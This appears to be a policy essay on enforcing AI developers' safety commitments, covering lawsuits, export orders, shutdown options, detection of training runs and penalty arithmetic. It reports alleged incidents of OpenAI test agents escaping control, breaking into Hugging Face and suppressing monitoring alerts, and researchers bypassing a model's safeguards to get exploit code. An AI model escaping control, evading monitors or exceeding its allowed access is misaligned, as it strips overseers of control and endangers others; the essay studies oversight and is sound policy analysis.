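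Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed safeguards while testing them, and overlooked signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that the company's assurances about secure testing were misleading and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

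OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. Some NCAA schools have also complained of being singled out. The complaint may be fair, but it is a weak defence, because an offence is still unlawful when others commit it too.

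The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law.

How much that last item would cost depends on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would total $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single breach. If the court instead counted each misleading statement to customers, 400,000 statements would cost a defendant $1 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one on advertising, after the trial judge had counted individual communications about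 a medical implant.

OpenAI therefore risks heavier penalties under the older laws than under the new one. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine, whereas the suit could force OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests its models. The disadvantage is that no developer could have predicted what such a case would lead to, and deterrence depends on what a company expects before it breaks the rule.

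The case may also lead cautious rivals to publish fewer reports, because Bonta quotes OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The NCAA reduces this problem by giving lighter penalties to schools that report their own violations, and California could offer something similar in a settlement. But OpenAI allegedly disclosed only 27 of 80 incidents, which would make a lighter penalty harder to justify.

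Four advocacy groups filed a broader case that month under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and argues that they "must be stopped" because they have no realistic plan to control their systems. It asks for a court order, not fines. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalty clause, so the groups couldn't have used it. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law normally have to show that they lost money or property themselves. That will be harder to show than the companies' worries about their own products, because the complaint can quote their chief executives expressing those worries.

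## How could an AI developer be shut down, and has anything like it been done?

No American law makes a shutdown the penalty for breaking a safety commitment. But in 2026 the US government's use of export law caused Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 19 days. That year the government also used purchasing law to bar military contractors from using any Anthropic model in their defence work.

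### Seven ways to stop a developer

A shutdown could range from withdrawing one product to closing the developer entirely. The speeds in this table are estimates for powers that nobody has yet used on a frontier developer.

| Form | Who could order it | Speed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | European Commission, under the AI Act; US Commerce Department, under disputed export powers | Months in Europe, hours in the US | Yes, within days |
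| Banning new training runs | A judge, by injunction; Congress, by a new law | Months or years | Yes, but rivals keep their lead |
| Revoking a licence | Nobody yet, because developers don't need one | Days, if a law allowed it | Yes |
| Cutting off chips or cloud computing | US Commerce Department, mainly against foreign companies | Hours for cloud, months for chips | Yes |
| Exclusion from government contracts | The Pentagon and other agencies, under purchasing laws | Days | Yes |
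| Deleting a model | US Federal Trade Commission, usually in a settlement | Years to investigate, then months | Only by training it again |
| Dissolving the company | A state court, at the attorney general's request | Years | Hardly ever |

The European Union has the clearest power to withdraw a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can "request" that a developer restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission can first open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. The Commission will probably find this easier than a recall.

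The Commission's power applies only in Europe, so a developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere. That power also works only while the developer still controls the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone can then keep a copy. As Just Security points out, nobody can withdraw a model after that.

No US agency has clear authority to ban new training runs, though a judge might order something similar in a case like California's against OpenAI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine (2026). Congress has not passed it. Casar has since called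 a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

The bill would do little to enforce safety commitments, because it would stop careful and careless developers alike. The equivalent in college sport would be abolishing football. A developer that expects to lose its business whatever it does has no extra reason to keep its promises.

A licence would give developers such a reason. Sam Altman recommended one to the US Senate in 2023, when he proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI and could "take that license away". Just Security's proposal has three parts: licences for training runs above a certain size, a risk assessment before a developer gets access to the computing power, and a regulator that can pause a model's release if its abilities exceed a limit set in advance. The Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could enforce those limits.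 The pause would not apply to training or testing, which makes it easier for the industry to accept. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so the pause would not have prevented that attack, and only the training licence could cover that kind of failure.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to build a way to shut their models down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Critics said that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from publishing open models, and that computing power was a poor measure of danger.

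Cutting off computing power appeals to regulators because so few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, a handful of manufacturers make them, and a few cloud companies rent them out. The Commerce Department can use export controls to keep chips from a foreign company, as it did with components for ZTE, but those controls don't cover a sale from Nvidia to a developer in California. A ban on buying chips would also work slowly, since the developer could keep using the ones it had. Losing a cloud supplier could stop training and service to customers the same day.

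The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has already ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite saying it would delete them. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the models it had built with the photos within 90 days. In 2022 the FTC made the weight-loss company WW International pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' proper consent.

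These orders take away more of what a company gained by breaking the rules than the NCAA can by striking a win from the records. However, they were penalties for misusing personal data, and a developer that skips a safety test hasn't necessarily done that. The models were also small. Deleting a frontier model could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer would fight such an order much harder than the maker of a photo app did. If it lost, it could train a replacement on lawful data if it had the time.

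The most literal death penalty would be to dissolve the company. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the attorney general has long been able to ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its corporate powers. But the company's models and chips would still exist, and someone would buy them. Dissolution could therefore ruin the shareholders and leave the dangerous model with a buyer who has less experience controlling it.

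### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an order from the US government. The company took both models offline that evening, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

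The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not directly tell Anthropic to shut anything down, but the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

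The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells rival models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rivals also report one another in college sport, but the NCAA investigates before it closes a team.

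Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, the Miami Herald reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

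On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the order completely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

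The department imposed the licence rule over a stated concern that a dangerous technology might spread, not as punishment for a broken safety commitment. Anthropic had warned when it released Fable 5 that people would probably find ways around the safeguards. But the settlement produced something close to a shutdown penalty. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes his warning that the department might impose the rule again "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

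Anthropic therefore operates under the threat of a new restriction, much as ZTE operated under a suspended ban after its first settlement. ZTE's agreement set the ban at seven years, but Lutnick's letter didn't say how long a new restriction would last. A promise to work "diligently" with the government is also vague enough that officials could find a breach whenever they want one.

### Was the June order legal?

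Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters have typically concerned particular buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

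The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives any technology. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, under the department's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

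The department could reply that access to a model is sometimes as good as a copy of it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. According to the essay, export rules already allow a similar risk. A company may give a foreign national in the United States a finished program without a licence, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct some of its source code. It is hard to see why the same rules should treat distillation more strictly.

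Mayer Brown, a law firm, raises further problems. The software industry had assumed that remote access was not an export, relying on three opinions the department published between 2009 and 2014. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The firm accepts that the fear of misuse by foreign military intelligence had some factual basis. But the regulation cited in the letter deals with particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the order also applied to Canadians.

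The department may well have exceeded its powers, but no court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Even a strong legal case may take too long to be worth bringing for a company that is losing customers every day, so an unlawful order can be about as effective as a lawful one.

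The department acted quickly partly because it consulted so little. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter did not need their approval and that this one had not gone through such a review. The order also harmed bystanders by cutting off customers all over the world. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch".

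Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. At the government's request, OpenAI had already agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Altman complained publicly about the process but went along with it.

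### The Pentagon's blacklist

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over one of the company's safety commitments. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and wanted to be able to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a post on social media. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, then announced online that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) observed in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited a legal authority. The formal letters followed within days and relied on two laws that allow the government to exclude suppliers it considers a danger to national security. Lawfare found only one publicly reported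 earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's original announcement banned all defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google are defence contractors, and Anthropic trains and runs its models on their computers. Read literally, the ban could have cut off most of the company's computing power. A military purchasing rule would then have shut down the whole company, without anyone having to show that its models were unsafe.

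Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. She called the official record behind it "slim". One of her strongest points, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after the designation. Officials would have been unlikely to do so if they had truly feared that the company would sabotage its software.

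In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the other designation during the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc's summary of the majority's reasoning in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation already under way. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's political views.

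The majority's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being willing to sabotage its software, because even an honest supplier can be unreliable in a war if its product might refuse an order. That reasoning makes the ruling easier to defend than the government's public statements, but it stretches the idea of a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

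Her reading seems the better one. Like any customer, the Pentagon could buy from somebody else if it disliked Anthropic's terms. Forbidding its contractors to use Claude in their military work is a more severe measure, which Congress presumably meant for suppliers that might deceive the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

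Courts can be slow to correct a severe penalty. Officials imposed the designation within a week of the first social media posts, but Anthropic waited almost six months for Judge Lin's ruling and more than six for the appeals court's. Anthropic survived the wait comfortably because its revenue was growing fast. A smaller developer that depended on military customers might have gone out of business before either court ruled.

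The designation also creates a bad incentive. Anthropic could probably have avoided it by dropping two of its restrictions, so another developer might conclude that making such promises is riskier than not making them. A shutdown power meant to enforce safety commitments could also discourage developers from making them if officials could decide, after a dispute, which commitments counted.

In March the government penalised Anthropic because Claude refused too many requests, and in June it restricted Fable 5 because the model might refuse too few. These positions are consistent, since the army and a criminal hacker are very different users, but a developer could not tell from them how to avoid the next order. A university can look up its likely punishment in the NCAA's grid. At Kessler's hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly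 made policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

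## Would the threat of shutdown deter an AI developer, or would no one carry it out?

The US government took two harsh measures against Anthropic in 2026, but neither punished a broken safety commitment. The threat of a shutdown would make developers keep such commitments only if the expected penalty exceeded the gain from a breach. The expected penalty is the chance of detection, multiplied by the chance that officials impose the penalty and by its cost to the company. A one-year ban on training new frontier models, the closest equivalent to SMU's punishment, could cost a developer a great deal and would harm the public much less than closing the company. But officials might well be afraid to impose it on a large developer.

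### What does a developer gain by breaking a commitment?

Skipping a safety test mainly saves time, which is valuable when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, although Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's revenue triples every year, and a test delays its next model and all later growth by one month, its revenue at any given time would be about 9% lower than without the test. For a company with sales of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's recent rate, that is roughly $500 million a month. The true cost is probably lower, because revenue also grows for reasons unrelated to the next model, but it would still be far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

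Investors further increase what a developer can gain from a release. CTech reported that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that might value it at $1 trillion. At that valuation, a release that led investors to value the company 1% more highly would be worth $10 billion to shareholders.

Competition does encourage some kinds of safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that developers have good commercial reasons to prevent frequent failures, such as a chatbot inventing company policies, because customers notice them. But a test for a rare catastrophe attracts few customers, and a start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind its rivals than about an accident that will probably never happen. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, said companies had more reason to cut corners because they found it hard to make believable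 promises about safety or to verify one another's (Fortune, 2024).

The gain from exceeding a compute limit is less certain. A larger training run usually produces a better model, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below the American legal threshold, and some of those were among the best at the time. A developer with good algorithms may therefore have little need to cheat. Anthropic also decided to postpone its next training run by at least six weeks, which suggests that a leading company can tolerate some delay, at least when it chooses the timing.

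### Could outsiders detect a forbidden training run?

Outsiders could probably detect a large training run in a data centre they were monitoring, because training makes the whole building's electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In each training step, which lasts about a second, thousands of chips first calculate at high power and then exchange their results at lower power. Serving customers doesn't produce such a steady rhythm.

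Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises they tried was effective. It drastically varied the amount of work in each step, which concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model, so a developer that cheated to get ahead would lose much of its advantage.

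These results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. Even at the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used for day-long observations, an honest data centre would trigger an alarm about once every three years. An alarm is therefore enough to justify sending an inspector, but not imposing a ban.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that training is hard to recognise on an individual chip, because all AI work consists of the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could instead try to account for most of the chips' time. If they could show that 95% of it went on permitted work, the remaining 5% might be too little for a forbidden run. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that no group could take part in a larger run.

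These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider hidden data centres the weakest point of any agreement to limit AI development. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can usually spot a site with the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by its cooling equipment, but 100 would fit inside a shipping container. Hidden data centres are a serious problem for an international treaty but a smaller one for a regulator watching OpenAI or Google, because secretly training a frontier model would currently take thousands of chips running for months. The number of chips needed will fall if algorithms keep improving.

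### Could outsiders detect a skipped test?

An outsider needs access to a developer's records or help from its staff to check whether it ran the safety tests it promised, because a power meter can't show that. Both access and staff help proved unreliable in 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn with a developer's permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company gave it figures on training runs and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to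 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who argued that only people with access to the unreleased models could see this acceleration.

Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since spreading its methods could make the race more dangerous. But a regulator could not punish a developer using evidence it had to keep secret, unless a court could examine that evidence in private.

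The assessment also suggests that developers judge themselves generously. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

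METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Crossing the threshold broke no promise, but if a ban on training had depended on that figure, the company would have had a much stronger reason to stay at 1.97.

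METR could check Anthropic's figures only because Anthropic agreed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would make detection less dependent on a developer's goodwill, though Congress would have to know what to ask for.

Employees are often in the best position to know about violations. A former player, not the NCAA, exposed the payments that led to SMU's shutdown. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the company had objected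 to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared staff would now be less willing to disagree openly about safety.

OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss the researchers, since companies are entitled to protect their secrets. But it has not explained publicly what they did wrong, so their former colleagues can't easily tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get them fired. That uncertainty could keep people quiet even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The company has also disbanded the team that assessed the risks of its models, according to a Financial Times report cited by CTech, so there is one fewer group that could notice a skipped test.

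### Who would a shutdown hurt?

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Closing its services would cut all of them off, but under a ban on new training they would keep the current models and could switch to a rival that released something better. OpenAI could use the chips it had reserved for training to serve customers faster. Regulators would need to exempt safety repairs, because developers sometimes have to train something new to make an old model safe. Anthropic did this in June when it built a classifier to get Fable 5 back online. An inspector would have to check that developers were not using such repairs to hide larger training runs.

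Governments also depend on a few developers. The Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it a supply-chain risk. Under a training ban, government agencies would keep the models they had and could buy newer ones from other companies. But the ban would be harder to defend if only the offender's models could do something the military wanted, and generals would probably ask for an exemption.

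The fear that foreign rivals would gain is a better argument against pausing the whole industry than against banning one company. If OpenAI stopped training for a year, the main winners would probably be Anthropic and Google, which are usually ahead of any Chinese developer. That would be bad for safety if the new leader was more careless than the old one, but it would not put a Chinese developer in the lead, though banning two or three American developers at once might.

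A developer's staff and its models would both outlast a shutdown. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Trout cites this as evidence that AI researchers can easily change employers, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Researchers might leave a banned company for its rivals as quickly as SMU's players left for other teams, and continue the same work there. Losing them would hurt the company, which makes the ban a stronger deterrent, but the ban would also slow dangerous research less than it seemed to. The model weights are a smaller problem under a training ban than under a full closure, because the company would still exist to guard them.

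A training ban would also leave the developer free to use its unreleased models internally. Its researchers could spend the year improving their algorithms and start a better training run on the day the ban ended. Officials could forbid that too, but they would then need to monitor every researcher's work as well as the data centres.

### Why the threat might work

Insurance can make companies less careful by covering their losses. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, found that even the most heavily insured businesses have no more than about $20 billion of cover. A year without training could cost the largest developers several times as much, and no payout would restore their lead. Trout also doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. They seem to believe that whoever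 builds human-level AI first will shape the future of humanity, so losing a year may be worse for them than losing the money.

The threat of a shutdown could also make milder penalties more effective, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued about regulation in general. A developer that might otherwise lose a year of training has a good reason to pay a fine or let inspectors in. Kessler used similar reasoning when he told Congress that developers now knew what his export-control agency could do. But as with ZTE, companies may need to see the penalty imposed before they believe the threat.

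The best argument for a severe penalty is that it has to deter developers before a catastrophe happens. Trout estimated from mid-2025 finances that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion in damages, but that the same bill might bankrupt several start-ups. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since then, so it could probably survive such a bill now. Hardly any developer could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears, so the enforcer has to threaten a serious penalty for skipping a test that might lead to such damage.

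Developers might benefit from a believable threat. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) mathematically models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a business that adapts the AI for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the adapting business could backfire. Stronger rules that apply to both companies could leave both better off than no rules at all, because each could rely on the other to do its share. This would answer Brundage's worry about promises that aren't believable. But the model assumes strict penalties, so it can't show whether a real regulator would impose them.

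### Why officials might not carry it out

The largest developers would have the best chance of escaping shutdown. President Trump rescued ZTE even though it was a foreign company. A president would face much more pressure to rescue an American company worth $1 trillion, with investors, suppliers and users in every state. Trout lists the expectation of a government rescue among the reasons companies take too little care. A small developer would have no such protection. The NCAA closed the tennis team at MacMurray College but repeatedly spared Kentucky and Kansas, and an AI regulator might follow the same pattern, even though the largest developers probably pose the greatest risk.

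Fear of a ban could also make developers hide their mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an alternative, a "safe harbor" that would reduce or waive the penalty for a company that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and fixes it. Serious violations and bad faith would not qualify. The NCAA gave similar discounts, but it also gave them to universities that cooperated only after they were caught. A regulator could partly avoid this problem by giving the discount only to developers that report a violation before anyone else finds it. Even then, Anthropic might not have invited METR in if the result could have stopped its training.

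Officials might also use the power for the wrong reasons. Judge Lin's finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic is a strong reason not to let a minister or president decide alone which developer may train, even though an appeals court upheld a separate designation. An independent panel with published rules would be safer but slower, and a developer could finish training a new model before the panel ruled.

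### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion by skipping a test and releasing a model before its rivals. It thinks there is a 40% chance that a regulator will find out and, if so, a 5% chance that the regulator will impose a one-year training ban. The ban would cost the company $100 billion. All four numbers are invented. The expected penalty is

*0.40 × 0.05 × $100 billion = $2 billion*

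which is well below the gain, so the developer skips the test. The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the other three staying the same, before the threat worked.

| Assumption | Starting value | Value needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $10 billion | Below $2 billion |
| Chance of detection | 40% | Impossible, since even 100% is too low |
| Chance that the regulator imposes the ban | 5% | Above 25% |
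| Cost of the ban | $100 billion | Above $500 billion |

Better detection would not be enough by itself. If the regulator caught every breach, the expected penalty would rise only to $5 billion. A harsher penalty might not help either, because the regulator would be less willing to impose it. Closing the company completely might cost it $1 trillion, but if the regulator did that in only 1% of detected cases, the expected penalty would be $4 billion.

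Whether the threat would deter a developer depends mostly on whether the regulator would carry it out. Once the regulator is reasonably willing to do so, the chance of detection becomes important. For a forbidden training run in a monitored data centre, that chance might be 90%, and the regulator would need to impose the ban in only about 11% of the cases it found to deter developers. If fear of the ban led developers to conceal more, and detection of skipped tests fell from 40% to 20%, the regulator would have to impose the ban in more than half of the cases it found.

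Even 11% is about 30 times the rate at which the NCAA closed teams in its major Division I cases. No American agency has clear authority to ban a training run, so a developer deciding today whether to skip a test could reasonably put the chance of a ban well below 5%.

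## Which penalties short of shutdown could be used?

A regulator that is afraid to ban a large developer from training needs penalties it would be willing to impose. Six are plausible, and each has a rough NCAA counterpart. The ratings in the table are judgements, because nobody has imposed any of these penalties on a frontier developer for breaking a safety commitment.

| Penalty | NCAA counterpart | Cost to the developer | Harm to others | Ease of checking | Can it be undone? |
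|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor | Probation | Low | Very low | Easy | Yes, except for leaked secrets |
| Revenue-based fine | Budget-based fine | As high as the law allows | Low | Easy | Yes, by a refund |
| Surrender of profits | Vacated wins | Equal to the gain, at most | Low | Hard | Yes, by a refund |
| Delayed release | Postseason ban | High | Moderate | Easy, except for internal use | No |
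| Cap on research computing | Scholarship cuts | High | Low | Moderate, with audits | Only for the future |
| Bar on executives | Show-cause order | Low for the company, high for the person | Low | Moderate | Only for the future |

### Monitors and fines

A school on probation mostly monitors itself and reports once a year. Annual reports would be too slow for a developer that releases several models a year, so a monitor would have to work inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic has since voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

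Amodei wants the law to require monitors at every frontier company. If it did, having a monitor would no longer be a punishment, so an offender would need a stricter one. The regulator could choose the monitor, as the Commerce Department did for ZTE, and let the monitor publish its findings without the company's permission. METR did not have that freedom when Anthropic removed evidence from its assessment. The main danger is that a monitor could leak valuable secrets or later take them to a rival.

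Fines are the easiest penalty to collect and to refund. In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for federal legislation on testing frontier models. Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models* reports that the proposal includes civil penalties tied to a company's worldwide annual revenue, and estimates that a company with revenue in the tens of billions could owe hundreds of millions or more. Amodei's accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, does not mention fines, so the evidence for them is second-hand.

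Revenue is a less reliable basis for a fine than a football budget, which is what a university spends on the team that cheated. Most of Google's revenue comes from advertising, so a fine of 5% of revenue could be out of proportion to a breach by its AI researchers. A start-up that has raised billions but has no sales would pay almost nothing. A law could prevent this by setting the fine at a share of revenue or a share of what the developer spent on training, whichever is higher.

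### Taking back the gains

When the NCAA vacates a team's wins, the university usually keeps the ticket money. An order to surrender profits would take the money, but someone would first have to work out how much of it came from the breach. If a developer skipped a test and released its model two months early, it would argue that most of its customers would have come anyway. The order also couldn't undo the lead the developer had gained over its rivals.

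Surrendering profits is not enough to deter a breach. A developer that is caught ends up where it started, and one that escapes keeps everything, so breaking the rule still pays on average. The regulator has to add a fine. If *p* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain and *F* the fine, the breach stops paying when

*p × (G + F) > G*, which means *F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p*

To deter a violation, the fine must be more than 1.5 times the gain if the chance of detection is 40%, and more than four times the gain if the chance is 20%.

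### Liability for a disaster

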